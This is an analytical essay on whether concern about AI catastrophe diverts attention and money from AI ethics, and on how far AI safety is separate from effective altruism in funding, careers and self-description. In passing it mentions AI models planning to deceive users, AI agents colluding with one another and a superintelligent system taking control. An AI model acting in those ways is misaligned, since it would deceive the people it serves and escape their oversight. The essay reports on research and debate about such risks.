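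*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion articles focused on AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published between 2000 and October 2023. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, even though Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, two well-known academics who warn about catastrophe, were active in the Swedish debate. The sample is very small for such a long period, and the three readers who classified the articles divided them up, so the result depends a good deal on individual judgement. Still, it counts against the idea that extinction dominated opinion pages everywhere.

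### Has AI safety taken researchers from AI ethics?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. They assigned each paper to a field by counting its keywords, and each author to a field by their papers. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between two people in the same field. The figure would be around 50% if researchers chose partners without regard to field, since the two groups are similar in size.

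The gap between the two fields is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller class them as mixed. The 83.1% is consistent with their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation excludes the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side. The overall figure therefore barely reflects the people most likely to connect the two fields.

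Roytburg and Miller also say that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection depends on a handful of people. Their detailed results give this figure for authors rather than papers, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Links between almost any two groups of scientists would depend on a few very well-connected people, so the result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

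None of this shows that one field has taken researchers from the other. Chemists and historians also rarely write papers together, but not because their fields compete for the same people. If anything, a wide gap in training and interests makes diversion less likely, because someone who designs algorithms for robots would probably not otherwise have studied discrimination in hiring. To show diversion, researchers would have to follow people's careers and find ethics researchers who switched to safety, or students who were torn between the two and chose safety because of its fellowships and salaries. This may well happen, given how much money donors have spent on recruiting students, but no study described here has measured it.

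Paper counts show no sign that safety research is displacing ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. Silva and Oduro, who sorted conference papers by different rules, found almost twice as many on ethics as on safety.

Many of the people such studies call safety researchers don't work on catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred pictures or mislabelled training examples that cause a program to misclassify images. Other common subjects were systems that nobody can monitor properly and systems whose designers specified the wrong requirements. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly, and they fell within the smallest of the review's eight categories.

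The method partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "robust", a common term in machine learning, as well as "safe" and "align". They left out forums such as LessWrong, which host much of the discussion of catastrophe, and stopped searching in November 2023. Their review therefore covers AI safety in the broad sense and is weak evidence about the work that effective altruist donors fund. It is still a useful warning against counting every safety paper as a loss to the study of present harms, because some safety research addresses present harms, such as medical programs that fail on unusual scans.

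### Would the money have gone to AI ethics?

Philanthropists appear to spend far more on preventing catastrophe than on AI ethics. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years. The known safety funders expect to give roughly nine times that amount in 2026 alone.

The comparison leaves out university salaries and public research grants, which support many AI ethics researchers. But the difference between individual organisations is also large. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, received $1 million from the Ford Foundation and $1 million from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021, each for two or three years. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to BlueDot Impact was more than ten times the size of those two grants combined.

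A large difference in funding is not evidence that AI safety took money from work on present harms, however, because most of the safety money comes from people who would probably have spent it on something other than AI. Without the fear of catastrophe, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would have had no particular reason to pay for audits of hiring software, and would more likely have given the money to global health.

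The main foundations that support AI ethics did not lose interest in 2023 either. That August, months after the extinction warnings, Ford gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than the total of its earlier grants to the group. It also gave Gebru's institute another $1.1 million. Two funders are a small sample. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have reflected views from the previous winter.

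Diversion is more plausible where one budget covers both kinds of harm. In the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, for example, a larger grant for keeping AI under human control leaves less for studying its effects on young people. Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety and also helped to pay for a review in which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ask the field to broaden its idea of safety. Such a donor could move money from either kind of work to the other, as could Anthropic employees with shares to give away.

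Nature's editors also worried about investment in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. This seems right about the boom as a whole, although some of the first investors in DeepMind and Anthropic invested because they feared what AI might do.

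### Has catastrophe pushed present harms off the agenda?

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from international summits. At the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on the risks of AI were on subjects related to catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI created a "visibility gap" by paying little attention to the many harms researchers had documented.

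The survey experiments do not test this reply, because officials decide what a summit discusses and whom to invite, even if the public remains as worried as ever about discrimination. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the two findings and reasonably conclude that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

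Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted those harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to the environment. Their review shows that governments had plenty of research to draw on, but it does not measure the gap between that research and the summits' agendas. To show that concern about catastrophe displaced the research, they would also have had to analyse what the summits discussed and why.

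The organisers said they made this choice because existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. The comparison is reasonable as long as someone else is dealing with the other harms. It also assumes those harms are local, which is doubtful when the same few American companies sell the same models worldwide.

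A 2025 article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, observed that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at that year's summit in Paris. It welcomed the shift for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. This is the distraction argument, but the article also said governments should understand the existential threat.

Laws are a better test of the distraction argument than summits, because the argument is that concern about catastrophe makes laws on present harms less likely. Joe Biden's executive order, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, covered both kinds of harm. Buolamwini, who had been making the distraction argument that autumn, called the order "quite comprehensive". A critic could answer that its firmest requirement for companies concerned powerful models, while much of the rest directed government agencies to study a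 problem or write guidance. The order was not in force long enough for anyone to see how well either part would have worked.

The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer, and it allows something close to a before-and-after comparison because the European Commission published the first draft in April 2021, two years before the public argument about extinction. As Bruinsma and colleagues describe, the law classes the risk that each use of AI poses to people as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants.

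While the EU's AI Act was in draft, legislators added a requirement that companies making the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". They also strengthened the law's protection against present harms by keeping the rules on everyday uses and requiring public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system.

The law has been put into practice less evenly. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. It said the technical standards were not ready, and companies had complained about the cost. Neither reason has anything to do with extinction, but the proposed delay gives some support to those who fear that present harms are always dealt with last.

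California's decisions in 2024 were the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm. He objected partly because the bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models.

### The premises of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues lay out the distraction argument as a set of premises, which makes it easier to see where it might fail. First, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

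- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

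They think the argument usually fails on causation. Executives do have a great deal of influence over AI policy, for instance, but tobacco and energy executives had influence over their own regulation without warning of catastrophe, and normally played down the dangers of their products. Frightening people about its own technology would also be a risky tactic for an AI company, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

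Some of the paper's evidence is thin. To show that companies take present harms seriously, it cites Google's decision to switch off an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. One embarrassing episode doesn't show how an industry usually behaves. A lack of evidence that talk of extinction has taken attention from present harms is also not evidence that it hasn't. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics will not regard the paper as neutral.

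They concede that some choices involve real trade-offs, even though the total amount of attention and money need not be fixed. Removing toxic and biased material from a model's training data may greatly help the people its output would otherwise insult but do nothing to stop a superintelligent system from taking control, and a company with one team of engineers can't always work on both problems.

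Whether such a trade-off is bad depends on how large the dangers are. In his reply to Nature, Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers wanted the chance of losing a space shuttle to be no more than 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a danger to the whole species calls for a far stricter standard than NASA's, at least as strict as the one we expect of airlines, which have a serious accident on about one flight in ten million. In his view, Nature's editors could not possibly have been sure enough to dismiss the risk.

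This is a good reason not to ignore catastrophe, but it does not answer the complaint about distraction. If Price is right, moving some attention from present harms to extinction might even be justified, but someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will see the same shift as a pure waste. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is, and better data on grants or newspaper articles won't settle it.

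### Problems the two fields share

Some people in AI safety have long thought that there is no need to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. But it is hard to find problems for which this is true.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for them in 3,550 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety laboratories and earlier reviews. They describe four ways in which the fields deal with each other. They can attack each other, ignore each other, or share a conference while talking past each other. The fourth way, which they recommend, is to be open about the disagreements and work together where interests overlap. They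 don't try to reconcile the two communities or their moral outlooks. They propose to start with problems that both already study, and they found seven kinds:

- AI systems whose workings nobody can explain;
- systems whose requirements or abilities people have misunderstood;
- unreliable tests of what AI can do;
- weak governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- systems that fail when conditions change;
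- deliberate misuse.

Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research. Someone refused a loan by a computer needs an explanation they can act on, such as which debt to pay off first. A safety team wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its users. Neither can get what they need if nobody can work out how the system reached its answer. Perhaps the clearest shared interest is in reliable tests. If a test's questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score means little, whether the test was for racial bias or for knowledge of biological weapons.

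Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the summaries of papers in the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain some of this, since such tools make researchers' prose sound the same. One of the two sorted all the papers into categories using only titles and summaries, so the seven shared problems are a rough starting point.

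Roytburg and Miller have more concrete suggestions. They want tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups fairly. Such a test could catch toxic-language filters that wrongly flag African American English, which a test of safety alone might miss. They also want conferences to hold joint sessions and have people from both fields review the papers. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring safety and ethics together, has tended to put them in separate tracks. They think each field has methods the other needs. Auditors could use interpretability, and safety researchers could learn from ethics researchers how to involve the people a system affects, which would help in deciding whose values an AI should follow.

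Joint work of this kind would probably have to come from funders as well as researchers, since separate budgets help to keep the fields apart. It would also leave out many subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some subjects almost entirely in AI ethics, including the environmental costs of AI, software that manages workers, and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. Almost nobody outside AI safety studies systems that improve themselves or AI agents that collude with one another. A funder who can afford only one more project still has to choose between subjects such as appeals against automated decisions and self-improving AI.

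## How separate is AI safety from effective altruism?

AI safety now extends beyond effective altruism but is still tied to it through funding and leadership. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI became worried independently of the movement, and others who came through it no longer call themselves effective altruists. But the movement's largest donors still provide more than half of the field's grants, and people with a history in effective altruism run many AI safety organisations.

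### Who says they are separate

Geoffrey Hinton never identified as an effective altruist. According to Fortune (2024), he was worried by how far AI had come in five years and by the way AI models share knowledge. When one copy of a model learns something, all the others can have it immediately, whereas teaching a person quantum mechanics is long and painful. Neither worry depends on a theory of charity or on how many people might live in the distant future.

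Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has said that ChatGPT made him rethink how soon machines might match people, and that he began to fear for his children and grandchild. In 1995, sixteen years before effective altruism got its name, Stuart Russell asked in his textbook with Peter Norvig what would happen if AI researchers succeeded.

Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, did have ties to the movement. Dario Amodei, an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, was already declining the "effective altruist" label in 2023. In March 2025 Wired quoted his sister Daniela as saying that she didn't identify with it and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

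*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the movement's main forum, compares these remarks with the record. Askell was the 67th person to take the pledge, and Daniela Amodei had told a podcast that her brother was a very early fan of GiveWell. An Anthropic employee replied that journalists can make anyone look bad by quoting them selectively. The employee identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee's description of Anthropic seems fairer than the one in either interview: "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though much less so than the movement's own organisations.

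Several organisations have also changed their names or their purposes.

| Organisation | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its name, and its effort to attract donors besides Good Ventures | Its mission, main donors and criteria for choosing causes |
| 80,000 Hours | Its focus, which became advanced AI in 2025 | Its name, and its practice of introducing readers to effective altruism |
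| Forethought | Its purpose, from research on global priorities to preparing for superintelligence | William MacAskill's prominent role |
| Long-Term Future Fund | It closed in 2026, and a new team started the Transformative AI Fund | The parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism |

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives practical reasons for dropping "Open Philanthropy", without mentioning effective altruism. Outsiders thought the organisation was the same as Good Ventures, or confused it with better-known groups. "Open" had partly referred to an unusual degree of transparency, but the staff no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with experts.

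These reasons are believable. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), so the old name did suggest too narrow a role. But an organisation looking for new donors also has a reason to avoid mentioning a movement with a damaged reputation. Ten months later, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage".

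The Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains in *Closing the LTFF* that it closed partly because its managers chose grants part-time and had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants Parikh was keenest on, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time Parikh had started to avoid grants that would cause the charity trouble.

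Parikh wanted the new team to use a new name so that donors would judge it on its own record. Giving What We Can is treating it that way, and its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that staff can't rely on their evaluation of the old fund when deciding whether to recommend the new one.

The scope has also changed. The old fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, though in recent years it had mostly funded AI work. Its successor will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. AI has therefore replaced longtermism as the fund's official purpose, but effective altruism's central charity still runs it.

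### Beliefs

A person can accept the case for AI safety without accepting effective altruism, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to work on it. A large part of the effective altruism movement also does not put AI first.

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. The results and the argument that followed appear in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 30% of the effective altruists viewed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes positively, and 35% viewed it negatively. About 25% thought such causes should be the movement's main focus, while 45% disagreed. The respondents had expected one another to be much more enthusiastic.

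Around 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. The effective altruists put more weight on compassion, and the alignment researchers put more on liberty. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers and two to one among the effective altruists, so some of these differences may reflect who works in computing.

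A researcher familiar with the larger surveys run by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, disputed AE Studio's account. In those surveys, members as a whole ranked global poverty slightly ahead of AI, but the most engaged members put AI and biosecurity first, as did the more than 500 respondents who worked for the movement's organisations. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were also highly engaged, since each spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes.

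The way AE Studio chose its respondents probably explains much of the disagreement. Its survey of effective altruists was meant for people who did *not* do technical alignment research. Members who had been persuaded by the argument for AI and had gone to work on it belonged in the other survey. The remaining active members had mostly chosen something else, so they unsurprisingly rated global health and animal welfare more highly. The results are good evidence that many committed effective altruists don't put AI first, but poor evidence about the movement as a whole.

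Rethink Priorities also asked members who were dissatisfied with the movement to explain why. About 22% mentioned its choice of causes, and 16% specifically mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

### Self-description

There appears to be no reliable figure for how many AI safety researchers call themselves effective altruists. AE Studio's surveys can't supply one, because they separated the two groups in advance. A figure for how many effective altruists work on AI is easier to find, but it is old. Around 2020, 18% of the movement's most committed members worked on AI.

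Even a good survey would be hard to interpret, because people with similar histories describe themselves differently. Many now say they are "EA adjacent", meaning they share some of the ideas or know the people but don't claim the name. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, explicitly rejected this phrase in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* and says he still identifies as an effective altruist. Others avoided the name long before it became embarrassing. One British member recalled that many people who worked on the movement's causes before 2020 would not have called themselves effective altruists, partly because its members liked to present it as a question rather than an identity.

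Parikh listed influential people in AI safety who had posted or commented on the Effective Altruism Forum, and considered all of them "at the very least EA-adjacent". The list, which MacAskill quotes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), includes the heads of METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, FAR.AI and Lightcone Infrastructure.

However, commenting on a forum is weak evidence that someone belongs to the movement. The list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about AI before the movement existed. Counting every forum user would exaggerate the connection between the two groups, though counting only people who accept the effective altruist label would miss much of it.

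### Money

People who work on AI safety without sharing effective altruism's beliefs can still receive money from its donors. In January 2026 Good Ventures gave US$700,000 to support Hinton's public work on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Hinton said that philanthropy was very important for AI safety, but that relying on it for most of the funding was a problem. He estimated that companies put 99% of their investment into making AI smarter and 1% into safety.

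Hinton had left Google to warn about AI more than two and a half years before the gift, so it can't explain his opinions. Russell had also raised his concerns before Open Philanthropy paid to launch his centre at Berkeley. Bengio had been speaking out for two years when he started LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025 with money from donors who included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The donors did not create these researchers' beliefs, but they have helped the researchers act on them and reach more people.

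Coefficient also continues to fund the movement itself. Berger told Smith that many of his staff came from outside effective altruism, such as a vaccine developer who just wants better vaccines, but added that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure". Coefficient's Effective Giving & Careers fund supports groups around the world that promote high-impact giving. When the organisation changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the effective altruism community among the areas it had supported, alongside global health, animals and AI safety.

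The claim that AI safety is separate from effective altruism is weak when it comes to funding. Someone could take a course in effective altruism, train in AI safety and join a research non-profit, all with funding from Coefficient. The claim is getting stronger as the OpenAI Foundation and other donors with no ties to the movement give more, though much of the wealth at Anthropic belongs to people who do have such ties.

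### Careers and institutions

People can now enter AI safety without going through effective altruism. MacAskill observed in 2025 that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Training programmes such as MATS recruit people directly, and some employers offered newcomers to technical safety research about $1 million a year, including shares. Anyone good at machine learning can therefore have ordinary career reasons to enter the field.

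Managers and grantmakers in AI safety are more likely than new researchers to have a history with the movement. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in early 2026 that the most impressive people trying to save the world usually told the same story about how they started. They wanted to do good, came across Peter Singer, read 80,000 Hours and argued about philosophy. Reardon was describing people he knew and admired, so they are not a representative sample. But his account fits with Parikh's list and with the state of the field ten years ago, when few people outside the movement would have hired or funded AI safety researchers.

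AI safety's institutions are only partly separate from effective altruism. Universities, government institutes and AI companies employ safety researchers without asking about their ethics, but some of the field's funding still comes from inside the movement. The Transformative AI Fund belongs to EA Funds, whose managers said in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that they wanted it to serve people looking for an "exemplar of EA-in-action".

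In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and of its sister fund for building the effective altruism movement also worked at Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that they would step down as chairs so that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy could make decisions more independently. This separated two of the movement's funders from each other but did little to separate either from AI safety.

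### Why people keep their distance

The collapse of FTX is the most obvious reason. In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, Reardon argued that the scandal had left effective altruists irrationally afraid of the label, because many felt responsible for a fraud they could not have prevented. The damage has lasted. In *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, more than three years after the collapse, Levine (2026) was still reminding readers of Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* column that the exchange was associated with the movement.

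Politics has also made association with effective altruism more damaging. MacAskill lists a left-wing backlash against the movement's billionaires, a right-wing one against California's SB 1047 and a third in the technology industry after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Since then, the Trump administration has cast effective altruists as the enemy in its online messages. Anyone who needs a meeting with its officials has a strong incentive to call their work "AI security" and not mention effective altruism.

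Recruitment is a less embarrassing motive. Reardon describes the old way of persuading someone to work on AI, which was to begin with the thought experiment of a drowning child, explain randomised trials, raise the suffering of animals, and finally discuss how many people a catastrophe could kill. A field that needs accountants, lawyers and lobbyists can recruit them better by telling them that AI might be dangerous and that the pay is decent. It can then drop what Reardon calls the other exotic requirements, such as veganism and pledges to donate.

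People who commented on Reardon's essay about FTX offered several more explanations. One compared the label to "Christian", a word that a liberal Episcopalian may prefer not to use with someone who has only met Mormons. Another thought that effective altruists wanted to look impartial. People discount a prediction when it comes from someone with a stake in it, as they would if a fan predicted that the New York Yankees will win the World Series.

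Some people simply disagree with the movement. One commenter had promoted it since 2012 but stopped identifying with it after deciding that its leaders didn't live up to their values. Another objected to what they saw as sympathy for racist and authoritarian views among its members. A third suggested that Anthropic's staff avoid the label mainly because many effective altruists think it may be wrong to build advanced AI at all, and Anthropic has already chosen to build it. A campaigner for PauseAI pulled away for the opposite reason, believing that much of the community was too close to the AI industry.

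Not everyone who works on AI safety shares the ethics of effective altruism. Effective altruists usually count the interests of animals, and many would count those of any AI systems that turned out to be conscious. Someone who works on AI safety to protect their own family or country need not care about either, and may dislike the idea that an AI could have rights.

One commenter did not know which of these motives they had. They might tell themselves they were being strategic for the sake of AI safety when they really just wanted to avoid a low-status label. This is probably true of many people.

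### How to tell a new name from a new view

People's own explanations are unreliable, so their actions are better evidence of what has changed. As far as effective altruism goes, Coefficient's change is a rebranding. It still chooses causes by the same criteria, spends mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and supports effective altruist groups. It has changed how it presents itself and how hard it looks for other donors.

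80,000 Hours did almost the reverse by keeping its name and changing its work. It now concentrates on AI because it applied the same principles and concluded that its readers can do the most good there. Its web team still teaches those principles and encourages readers to join the movement.

When someone dropped the effective altruist label is another clue to why they did. If they dropped it in the winter of 2022 but kept the same job, friends and opinions, the most likely reason is the collapse of FTX. The commenter who left over the behaviour of the movement's leaders did so before leaving became popular, and could say what had changed their mind.

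Daniela Amodei's remark to Wired is harder to classify because she called the term "effective altruism" outdated without saying which of the movement's ideas she had given up. Some critics on the forum treated her remark as a lie. More charitably, she may have meant that she didn't want to talk about the movement, or that she disagrees with it about AI. Neither reading explains why she didn't just say she used to be involved.

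What Anthropic's founders do with their money may be better evidence of their ties to effective altruism than what they call themselves. All seven have promised to give away most of their shares, which is consistent with effective altruism but also with ordinary philanthropy. They will have kept the movement's central idea if they choose causes by comparing how much good each dollar does, but if they give mostly to their old universities, they were probably sincere in distancing themselves from it.

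### What is the movement for now?

Some people in AI safety think effective altruism has done its job. In an essay for a meeting of the movement's leaders in October 2025, MacAskill said he often met this attitude at Constellation, a Berkeley office used by AI safety groups. People there tended to see effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away, and didn't mind. Others wanted it to go back to global health, animal welfare and persuading people to donate.

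MacAskill proposes a third option. He wants effective altruists to take on the wider job of making sure that society copes well with artificial general intelligence (AGI). That would include problems that AI safety tends to neglect:

- whether AI systems themselves can be harmed;
- what sort of character companies should give them;
- how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power;
- who should control resources in space.

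He suggests that these newer causes should make up at least 30% of what the movement teaches, and that preparing for AGI in general should take up about half of its public online debate. Perhaps 15% of members would work mainly on the newer causes at first, and more later. He would keep the existing work on poverty, animals, pandemics and AI safety.

MacAskill gives three reasons. He thinks these problems together are at least as important as alignment and engineered pandemics, and far fewer people work on them. He also thinks the movement has become "intellectually adrift", with an underwhelming forum and many of its best thinkers elsewhere, and that hard new questions would revive it. Finally, he argues that because nobody has a settled plan for advanced AI, AI safety still needs people with the movement's habits of thought, who will notice an important problem that others have missed and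 drop their current project to work on it.

The first reason depends on how likely an AI takeover is. MacAskill accepts that someone who thinks a takeover is very likely will want to work on little else. But he says that some people who worry about it much more than he does still agree with him, to varying degrees. He also admits that the new causes can't absorb many people yet, because they have few organisations or training programmes. He compares them with AI safety in about 2014.

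His evidence for the third reason is thin. He says he can't share many of the best examples, so he relies on Parikh's list of successful people. The movement found, trained and funded many of the people on that list when almost nobody else would, so their success doesn't show that outsiders with the same support would have done worse. Effective altruists may well be unusually good at this work, but the list is not enough to show it.

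Funders have so far made little use of the proposal. The Transformative AI Fund cites MacAskill's essay as a guide to the kinds of work it might fund beyond reducing catastrophic risk, but expects such grants to be a small minority.

His plan also wouldn't reassure members who think AI has already taken over the movement. One of them, replying to Reardon's essay, described how Forethought had changed. Under its earlier name, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, it had funded dozens of doctoral students from many fields and brought them together in Oxford for a month. It now mostly publishes its own staff's research on superintelligence. At conferences, this member mostly talked with people in AI who could rarely help and sometimes looked down on other work. They asked why anyone working on something else should belong to the movement if it has decided that AI safety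 is the answer.

The member also said that money for other causes had dried up, which was an exaggeration. Someone pointed out that donations through Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, had risen from $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024. A job board popular with effective altruists had just listed 148 new jobs and classed only 10 of them as AI safety. The member admitted overstating the point but thought they were both partly right. Better funding wouldn't answer the rest of the complaint, because people who care about malaria can have nobody to talk to even when a malaria charity is well funded.

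Reardon fears for AI safety rather than for the older causes. If the field recruits people without discussing what a good future would look like, it may end up with influential organisations whose staff have forgotten what the influence was for. This could happen gradually, as new employees bring in other priorities and the people most worried about catastrophe leave. Reardon had a stake in the argument, having just started a project to revive local effective altruism groups, but accepts that a professional field with no ideology is worth trying.

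Reviving those groups will be difficult because, as another commenter said, half of the people who might come think AI is by far the most important thing happening and the other half think it is overhyped, so few courses would suit both. Reardon replied that this was exactly what effective altruism was for, since people ought to come to it to compare causes before making up their minds.
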